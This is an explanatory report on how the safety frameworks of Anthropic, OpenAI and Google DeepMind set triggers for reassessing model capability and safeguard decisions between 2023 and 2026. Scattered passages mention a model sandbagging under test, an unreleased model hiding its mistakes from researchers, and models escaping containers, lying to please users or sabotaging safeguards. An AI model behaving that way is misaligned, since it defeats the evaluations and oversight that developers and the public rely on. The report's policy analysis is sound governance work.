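# Reassessment triggers in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

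## What a reassessment trigger is and how to tell whether one was used

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

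Under a safety framework, the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and decides what protections it needs, usually just before release. A reassessment trigger is the wording in the framework that sets when the developer must revisit an earlier decision.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote three of the earliest frameworks, and all three have revised them since:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2026) dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023, 2.0 to 15 October 2024, 2.1 to 31 March 2025 and 2.2 to 14 May 2025. Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026, 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April and 3.3 on 26 May. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December.
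- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policies. Version 2 followed on 15 April 2025. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In August 2026 the company said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
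- Google DeepMind, the lab behind the Gemini models, has a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The version history in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) runs from 1.0 on 17 May 2024 through 2.0 on 4 February 2025 and 3.0 on 22 September 2025 to 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks.

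### The two determinations

The capability determination is the developer's decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold named in its framework. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is the point at which a model can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with score levels set in advance and compiles the results into a report. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then considers the scores but is not bound by them. It either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study.

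Sometimes the evidence stays ambiguous, and a developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule that out. This is a precautionary designation, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the company has made them. A developer can also confirm a tentative initial judgment before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level.

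The safeguard determination is the developer's decision that the protections on a model are sufficient for its capabilities. Those protections include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running monitors that catch misuse, and limiting who gets access. At OpenAI, staff list the ways a deployment could cause severe harm, match each one to the safeguards against it, record how well those safeguards work, and estimate the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether that risk is small enough, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. When a model has reached one of Google's main thresholds, Google also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable in the planned use.

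The safeguard determination depends on the capability determination. If a company finds that a model is below every threshold, it does not have to show that the safeguards for those thresholds are sufficient. Google deems the risk from such a model acceptable because the model should lack the abilities that the dangerous scenarios require. If a company underestimates a model's capabilities, it can therefore release the model with the wrong classification and without having to show that its safeguards would hold.

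### How a sound decision goes bad

A company makes both determinations on the evidence it has at one moment, and the model then stays in use for months or years.

Users often get more out of a model than its testers did. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 5 percent of single attempts. If a user runs it 50 times and can recognize a right answer, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Better prompts and software tools around the model can also improve results, and people keep inventing them after release. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use.

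Testers can also miss things that they already knew how to look for. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it reviewed its own compliance and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (drawing many answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning). The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated what its models could do. Tests could also mislead because of "sandbagging", where a model behaves differently under test than in real conditions. OpenAI lists this among its research topics.

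Safeguards weaken mainly through jailbreaks, which are inputs or techniques that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. A jailbreak refutes the safeguard determination only if it goes beyond what the company's estimate of residual risk already allowed for. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, a stronger set of protections that it had not yet activated, Anthropic assumed that people would find jailbreaks after release and included a procedure for patching them quickly. OpenAI lists the time needed to patch a newly known jailbreak among the possible measures of how well its safeguards work. A universal jailbreak that survives several patches would go beyond an estimate that allowed only for occasional jailbreaks patched within days.

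The way a model is used can also change. A company may let customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or add a major feature. OpenAI treats such changes as new deployments under its framework if they make its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Customers can also change how they use a model on their own, for instance by connecting it to laboratory equipment or a company's internal network.

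Reopening a determination after new information arrives can lead to a looser decision or a stricter one. Google, for example, considers its own release less likely to add risk if a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker protections.

### The six parts of a trigger clause

A trigger clause that an outsider could hold a company to would need six parts. The table below lists them and marks which ones appear in a one-sentence clause at the end of the safeguards section of OpenAI's 2025 framework. OpenAI commits there to validate the information it has received and to "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" if it finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected".

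| Part | What it settles | In OpenAI's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen | Present: safeguards fail to work as expected |
| Standard of evidence | How sure the company has to be | Present but undefined: "reasonable evidence" |
| Decider | Who judges that the trigger is met, and who settles what follows | Missing: the only subject is "we" |
| Required action | What the company must then do | Present: validate the information and review the safeguards |
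| Deadline | By when it must act | Missing |
| Disclosure | Whom it must tell, and what | Missing |

The parts that are present also have gaps. "As expected" needs a baseline. OpenAI's process for choosing safeguards includes setting an efficacy threshold for each, which could serve as that baseline, but the clause does not refer to it. The company need only hold a review, which may leave the old decision intact, and the clause does not require it to restrict the model while the review runs. The triggering event concerns only safeguards, so evidence that a model is more capable than the company had thought would not trigger a review under this clause.

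The rest of the framework narrows some of these gaps. OpenAI makes the SAG responsible for assessing safeguards, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework includes a fast track for risks that develop rapidly but doesn't specify a number of days. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning and, for models above the High threshold, information about safeguards, but it ties that promise to "major deployments", not to a review that begins months after one. It does not specify who judges whether an incoming report amounts to reasonable evidence. A researcher who sends in a jailbreak cannot tell from the text whether the report met the standard, when to expect an answer, or whether an answer will ever be public.

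Anthropic's early experience supports some looseness in wording. It is a reasonable argument against a short, rigid deadline, but a much weaker one for a clause with no deadline, because a company can't be late without one. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval for testing. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic said that its teams had used the extra time to get better results out of the models. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

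### Schedules, new models and field evidence

Anthropic's three-month interval was a time-based trigger. Other triggers apply when the developer produces something new. Google, for instance, considers a fresh assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and when it believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

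Field evidence is information about a model that appears after its release, such as jailbreaks, misuse, incidents and outside studies. Google says its risk assessments, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated" as a result of monitoring, including information about incidents, but this wording does not require an update. A material update to a safety case goes to "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify.

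OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has both sorts of trigger. Every six months the company decides whether to update its risk report for its most capable models. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it also commits to a new risk assessment, followed by an update, if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples include a serious incident and a change in use that materially increases risk. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers written in advance for that model, and they would be much more precise than a general phrase like "reasonable grounds".

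Outsiders can see when a scheduled date arrives or a model launches. With field evidence, someone inside the company has to decide that the evidence is good enough to trigger a reassessment, and that company has a product on the market. Yet only field evidence can reopen a decision about a model that the developer is not changing and that is not due for a scheduled check. A determination about a new model does not reopen decisions about existing models. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it was judging a model it had not yet released, and its earlier determinations about models already in use did not change.

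### Four classes of response

Once an event has happened, the public record of the company's response falls into one of four classes:

1. Formal reassessment. The company publicly says that it reopened a determination under its framework, and it states the outcome.
2. Framework cited, but no determination or outcome published. The company connects the event to its framework and leaves readers without a result.
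3. Informal resolution. The company patches the flaw, bans the accounts or rolls back the model, and makes no public reference to a framework determination.
4. No public record. The company has published nothing about a response.

Suppose an outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak in March. If the company only announces a patch in April, the response is an informal resolution. If the announcement also says that the company is looking at the matter under its safety framework, but no result follows, the response belongs to the second class. It becomes a formal reassessment if the company later says that it reviewed its safeguard determination and found the protections still sufficient. A review that confirms the original decision also counts, as long as the company discloses the review and what it found.

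An informal resolution, such as a patch within hours, may protect people better than a careful report three months later. But it does not show whether the company still had good grounds for its original judgment, or whether another technique could exploit the same weakness.

This method can miss internal reviews, which may leave no public trace. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning internally and lets employees request a summary, so it could carry out a full reassessment without anyone outside the company knowing. Google aims to share information with governments when a model at one of its main thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and such exchanges can stay confidential. "No public record" therefore does not mean that a company did nothing, and the number of formal reassessments on record is a minimum.

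## Anthropic's policy: from fixed testing intervals to periodic Risk Reports

Anthropic included its most specific trigger for reassessing a released model in its first policy, in September 2023, and later dropped that trigger. Over nine versions, the company has moved away from fixed tests with fixed consequences. It now publishes regular risk reports, and its leaders decide case by case how to respond to them.

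### Version 1.0: a testing schedule and a rule for released models

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real risk of catastrophe yet. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. To detect when its models were approaching ASL-3, the company promised to test them after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and also every three months.

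Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also counts improvements in method. If a new technique lets engineers use the same compute to match a model that would have needed four times as much under the old methods, effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicts a test text. The three-month interval was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning and better software tools.

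Anthropic paired the fourfold testing interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to set its tests so that they gave a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model with effective compute C narrowly missed the warning level, the next test would come at 4C, a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level of about 6C.

Anthropic also planned for the possibility that testing before release had underestimated a model's capabilities. If it became apparent that a released model could reach the warning level, the company said it would "halt further deployment to new customers" and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found a safety emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. It would then conduct a detailed post-mortem and change its policy. Because of the buffer, it expected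 that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether.

This clause is strong on two of the six parts of a trigger clause, the event and the action. Checking whether a model reaches a set score is easier than checking whether safeguards work "as expected", the phrase in OpenAI's 2025 clause. The halt on new customers did not have to wait for the outcome of a review. But Anthropic set no deadline, did not say who would decide, and promised disclosure only to affected customers.

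The clause covered only capabilities, and Anthropic had a separate rule for jailbreaks. Once it learned of a flaw that could enable catastrophic harm, it would patch the flaw promptly, for instance within "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". If a user would need ten weeks to do such harm with a jailbroken model, Anthropic would have five weeks to fix the flaw. This rule was one of the ASL-3 measures, so it did not apply to any model the company had at the time.

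### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: six months, and firm consequences

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the policy no longer included the clause on released models. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) lists the notable changes since 2023 but does not mention the removal. A change in method may explain the removal. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require an argument, backed by the best tests available at the time, that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. Without fixed tests, a clause about released models that turned out to pass one no longer had a clear meaning.

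Anthropic made that change after reviewing its first year under the policy. Besides the round of tests that finished three days late and the missing testing techniques, it reported two other lapses. Staff had replaced placeholder tasks in the autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. In one domain, they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. However, the missing buffer weakens the case for the old clause, because the buffer was Anthropic's reason for expecting that an under-tested model could usually stay in service.

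The new schedule was looser. Under version 2.2, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment of a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have gone through one. That meant either a fourfold gain in effective compute, measured on tests relevant to the risks, or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it could not measure those gains directly. The rule also covered existing models, so on a plain reading an unchanged model would need testing again because people had had six months to learn how to use it better. Testing and the decision should "ideally" take no more than about a month.

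The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who carries out and interprets the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment early in response to field evidence. Anthropic named no event that should prompt the RSO to do so. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Such an advance by users was an obvious event to name, because a condition of the original decision would no longer hold, yet the company had no duty to reassess the model before the six months were up.

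Anthropic was much firmer about how it would respond to a bad result. If it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it, which made precautionary designation mandatory. The model then needed ASL-3 protections. If the company could not put them in place immediately, the chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain responses, switching users to a weaker model in one domain, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic committed to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one until it could meet the ASL-3 deployment standard. If the problem was security against theft, it would delete the model's weights. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

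The ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, also covered the period after release. The company had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully helping an attacker cause a catastrophe. The standard no longer included the half-the-time figure from 2023. Anthropic also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was "operating within the accepted risk range", and to review performance at reasonable intervals, for instance by monitoring its jailbreak bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. It had to revisit and re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

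Evidence specified in advance is a good basis for a reassessment trigger because it gives a baseline against which to judge a new jailbreak. But Anthropic did not state that results outside the accepted range would reopen the safeguard determination before the annual date. Its staff did have to prepare and rehearse a response to severe jailbreaks, including cutting off access in an emergency, but they could carry out that response without revisiting the determination.

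### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced this structure in February 2026, explaining that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. It was also getting harder to judge whether models could automate AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective assessment than it would like.

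Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", and noted that government action on AI safety had been slow. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations alone.

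Critics object that Anthropic removed the promise that had made the policy worth having. In 2023 it promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its safety measures, and many people took this to be binding whatever its rivals did. These critics argue that a commitment isn't real if the company can rewrite it just before it becomes hard to keep. Defenders reply that the policy was always going to change, and the 2023 version did include a procedure for amending it with the board's approval.

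That reply is only partly convincing. A reader in 2023 could expect new thresholds and better tests, but had little reason to expect Anthropic to relax its own standards because of its rivals' conduct. Anthropic had specifically refused, in a footnote, to lower a safety level just because other companies' models were dangerous too. But the change was gradual. By version 2.2, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections.

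The rewrite's main effect on reassessment was to loosen the link between a finding and the response to it. If a model failed its assessment under version 2.2, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections or take it off the market. Now the chief executive and the RSO weigh the finding and decide what to do. One argument for the change is that when a finding automatically brings heavy consequences, the people assessing the model have a reason to avoid reaching it, and ambiguous tests give them room to do so. But outsiders can no longer work out in advance what Anthropic has to do after an unfavorable finding.

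The policy still sets one fixed minimum, which applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic will keep protections for these models at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs) at least as robust as its first generation. A jailbreak could in principle show that the classifiers had fallen below this minimum, but Anthropic set no procedure for deciding whether a given jailbreak does.

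### What a Risk Report has to reopen

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every released model, along with internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) For each model, Anthropic must present its evidence about capabilities and behavior, describe the protections in place and how well they work, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Because every report covers the released models again, it is in effect a scheduled reassessment of both the capability and the safeguard determination.

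Anthropic also has to review some past decisions and discuss whether they look reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information that has come to light". This requirement applies only to decisions to deploy a model inside the company between two Risk Reports, which no report would otherwise examine. It does not cover public releases. Anthropic will assess a publicly released model as it stands in its next report, but it does not have to reconsider whether the original decision to release the model was sound.

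Similar rules apply when safeguards change. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. The next report must cover noteworthy changes, including temporary ones, and their effect on overall risk. This duty would clearly apply if staff switched off a classifier for a week, but probably not if an outsider found a way around a classifier that was running as described, because the company's practice would not have changed. The jailbreak would belong in the discussion of how well the safeguards work, where Anthropic has more freedom to choose what to include.

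### Off-cycle updates

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks" from chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. The second is when it determines that an internally deployed model "could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" that "significantly exceed those of all models" it has publicly analyzed for those risks. In the second case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of that determination.

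Both conditions were broader in version 3.0. The changelog dates the revision to version 3.3, in May 2026, and calls it a refinement.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The new model is significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report | The new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has analyzed in any public document |
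| Internal model | It could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, in any of the policy's risk areas | It could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those of every model already analyzed in public |
| What Anthropic publishes | How the model changes the analysis in the Risk Report | An analysis of the model's own risks |

Suppose a Risk Report in February covers model A. In April Anthropic releases the much stronger model B and analyzes its risks in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. In May it releases model C, which is slightly stronger than B. Version 3.0 would have required an off-cycle discussion of C because C is far ahead of A. The current wording doesn't, because C is only slightly ahead of B, and the analysis of B is already public. This change avoids near-duplicate analyses and loses little information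 if the analysis of B was thorough. The narrower rule for internal models loses more information, because an unreleased model that raised only the risk of biological weapons could have triggered the 30-day deadline in February 2026 but no longer can.

Neither condition covers new field evidence about a released model, such as a universal jailbreak, a misuse campaign or an outside study showing unexpected abilities, because it does not amount to the release of a new model. As far as publication goes, such evidence waits for the next Risk Report.

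The conclusion goes too far for internal models, because the comparison there is about risk, not capability. If Anthropic's monitoring caught an unreleased model hiding its mistakes from the researchers who use it, the company might determine that the model poses a greater misalignment risk than any model it has publicly analyzed, even though its capabilities had not changed. The 30 days would then begin. Once the company has published an analysis of the model, such a finding can no longer start the 30 days, at least on a literal reading, because a model cannot pose a greater risk than every model in a group that includes it. A released model will normally have a system card, so it will usually be in that group.

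More than six months can pass before a Risk Report covers new information about a released model. Each report describes Anthropic's models and actions as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may include newer information but does not promise to cover it completely. If a researcher reports a jailbreak the day after the coverage date, the upcoming report need not mention it, and the next report may not appear until about seven months after that date. On a three-month cycle, the longest delay would be about four months. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 of the policy so that staff would not have to add very recent events at short notice.

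Anthropic can still act sooner, for example by patching a jailbreak the same day. Since version 3.1, it has also stated explicitly that it may pause development or deployment even when the policy does not require it. But outsiders may have to wait for the company to report whether its earlier judgment still holds.

### Who decides

Anthropic wrote both off-cycle conditions with "we" as the subject, as OpenAI did in its safeguards clause, so they don't name who decides. The RSO makes judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy, and so would presumably decide whether a model's risks "significantly exceed" earlier ones. For Risk Reports, the policy explicitly gives the chief executive and the RSO the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it.

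After approving the report, they promptly share it and their decisions with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic has described as an external body. Version 2.2 had required them to share a decision to deploy before going ahead with it. A decision to go ahead now needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk already coming from other developers. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

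Version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report for any reason. This gives a body outside management a way to respond to field evidence. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The review examines the Risk Report, not a model. Reviewers can publish disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk, or report privately if the review is private. They cannot reverse a determination, and this power does not allow the Trust to do so either.

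Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. The company has defined that term three ways in five months. In February 2026 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Since April a model also counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The alternative test is whether the overall pace of progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

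In July Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI was greatly speeding up research but other sources of progress had slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The same evidence could lead to a different determination after a revision, so comparing determinations over time requires checking which definition was in force.

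Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company must investigate promptly. If it substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board and "may" notify the public. An engineer who knew that a safeguard was weaker than described in the latest Risk Report could start this process without waiting for the next one. However, the process concerns compliance, so it would not apply if the company had followed its policy but misjudged a model.

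### The separate framework for California

Anthropic addresses legal requirements in other documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework responds to SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The company released the framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), less than two weeks before the law took effect.

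The framework covers areas that the RSP largely leaves open. Anthropic says it addresses cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. It sets out tiered evaluations of models for these risks. Version 3.4 of the RSP has no separate capability threshold for cyberattacks and does not include them in either off-cycle condition. If hackers showed that a released Claude model was much better at breaking into networks than Anthropic had believed, the compliance framework would be a more natural place than the RSP to look for a duty to respond.

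Bloomberg Government reported that the plan also sets out how Anthropic would respond to a safety incident. An incident is field evidence, so this part of the framework comes closer than the off-cycle rule to addressing models already in use. But responding to an incident does not necessarily mean reopening a determination.

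## OpenAI's policies: the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in much the same way as Anthropic's policy. In the first version, OpenAI tied testing to growth in effective compute and planned a monthly risk report to its board. It dropped both rules in 2025. The current version has five clauses that can lead OpenAI to reassess a model or its safeguards, but none sets a deadline in days. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a six-monthly check and a firmer duty to reassess, though that duty applies only to models covered by EU law.

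### The beta of December 2023

In the beta version, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each area had two ratings, one without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower. It kept the ratings in a Scorecard, which it planned to update frequently.

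OpenAI intended to test models "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", according to AGORA's copy of the text. This included tests whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's policy at the time set the interval at every fourfold increase, so if effective compute rose sixteenfold, OpenAI would have tested about four times and Anthropic twice. But Anthropic also promised to test every three months, while OpenAI set no calendar interval.

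Under the Preparedness Framework, the Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board, although the recipients could change the frequency. The report drew on test results, misuse that OpenAI had observed, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Evidence from a model's use after release could therefore change its rating through the team's monthly reports. Suppose users showed that a released model could guide people with basic training through making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards did not stop them. The team would include this in its next monthly report and could propose a rating of high. The SAG would assess the proposal, the leadership would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. OpenAI had promised not to "continue with deployment"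 of a model at that level until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. Read literally, the promise covered released models too, although OpenAI may have had only launches in mind. OpenAI did not say how strong the evidence for a new rating had to be, or promise to tell the public when a rating changed.

The Preparedness team could ask the SAG to fast-track a report in rare cases where a severe risk developed rapidly, for example because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety had changed. OpenAI did not specify how many days a fast-tracked review should take. The SAG was also to call safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year, so that staff could practice responding to a fast-moving emergency and see how their response held up under business pressure.

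In version 2, OpenAI gave drills a lower priority and said it would concentrate on continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards. That work can reveal a weak safeguard but, unlike a drill, does not test how quickly the company's leaders would respond to one.

### Version 2: five clauses

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the Scorecard with Capabilities Reports, which record a model's test results before a deployment. A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the protections and the remaining risk. The monthly report and the rule on effective compute disappeared. These are the clauses that can now lead OpenAI to look again:

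| Event | Deadline | Named decider | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changes how it deploys a model | Before the change goes live | The SAG, if it is unclear whether the framework applies | Only for "major deployments" |
| An update turns out to be unexpectedly capable | Before the update goes live | The SAG, if it is unclear whether the framework applies | Only for "major deployments" |
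| Better ways of drawing out a model's abilities appear | None | None | None |
| Safeguards seem to be failing | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety changes | "Urgently", with no number of days | The SAG processes the report, but nobody in particular has to request it | None |

The firmest clause concerns changes that OpenAI makes itself. Suppose a Safeguards Report relies on the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI then wants to let customers fine-tune the model. Customers might train the refusals away, so the report would be "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI would have to run its automated tests for the new deployment and send the results to the SAG before offering the feature. The clause doesn't need a separate deadline, since OpenAI controls the launch date. However, the SAG settles only cases that someone has recognized as ambiguous,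 so if a product team assumes that the old reports still apply, nothing in the clause brings the change to the SAG's attention.

The framework covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is partly circular, because OpenAI may have to test an update to learn that it is unexpectedly capable. Everyday product testing could reveal a large general improvement but would probably miss one in virology alone. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model derived from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. Under the beta's crude doubling rule, staff had a number to check even when nobody suspected a problem.

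OpenAI also monitors new techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and it will "reassess our evaluations as needed". That wording covers the tests but not the decisions OpenAI has already based on them. A better technique would lead to a harder test for the next model, but OpenAI has no duty to run that test on models already in use. Anthropic's version 2.2 required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in such techniques, even for an unchanged model.

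OpenAI's partial answer is that its assessments already take this uncertainty into account. A modest improvement in technique should not overturn a decision that allowed for one. But OpenAI doesn't state how much improvement it allows for, so an outsider can't tell when a new technique has exceeded that amount.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes a broader commitment to reassess safeguards than the framework itself contains. The announcement refers to an "ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges", but the clause in the framework covers only evidence that safeguards are failing. An outside study showing that a released model is far better at virology than OpenAI had believed would be new evidence, but it would not trigger a review under the clause.

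An appendix gives examples of what "as expected" could mean. OpenAI's possible measures of safeguards include how common jailbreaks are in existing deployments, the results of public jailbreak bounties, and how quickly human monitors catch misuse. For a model that might act against its instructions, evidence against the safeguards would include attempts to escape a container (a closed-off computing environment) or lies told to please a user. Any of these could serve as a trigger if OpenAI set a threshold in advance and published it. But OpenAI calls the list illustrative and does not commit to any particular measure.

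An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the safeguards sections generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but without a stated level of confidence, nobody can tell how much contrary evidence would overturn a judgment that safeguards meet this standard, which leaves the trigger for reassessment unclear.

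The beta did have a fixed standard, a rating of medium or lower, but OpenAI had a good reason to change how it measured safeguards. It used to rerun the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, an approach it now calls flawed. Such a test mostly measures whether the model refuses the test questions, and gives little evidence of whether a determined attacker could get around the refusals. OpenAI could have adopted a better measure and still stated how much confidence it required.

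The fast track is the only one of the five clauses that plainly covers a new understanding of a model that OpenAI has not changed. Its wording is almost the same as in the beta, except that "we" can now request it, where the Preparedness team could before. The request is still for the SAG to process "the report" urgently. In the beta, this clause came directly after the rule on monthly reports. Version 2 has no monthly report, and staff prepare the remaining reports for deployments. If worrying evidence arrives about a model released months earlier, someone has to write a report before the SAG can process it urgently.

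OpenAI also lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category, an area it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. If a model at High or Critical capability proves able and inclined to sabotage its safeguards or deceive the systems that oversee it, OpenAI would require a safeguards case that holds up against that behavior, though it describes this only as a "potential response". This would be a useful trigger because it is based on what a model does.

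### The Frontier Governance Framework

When OpenAI announced its second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in losses in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, whereas OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

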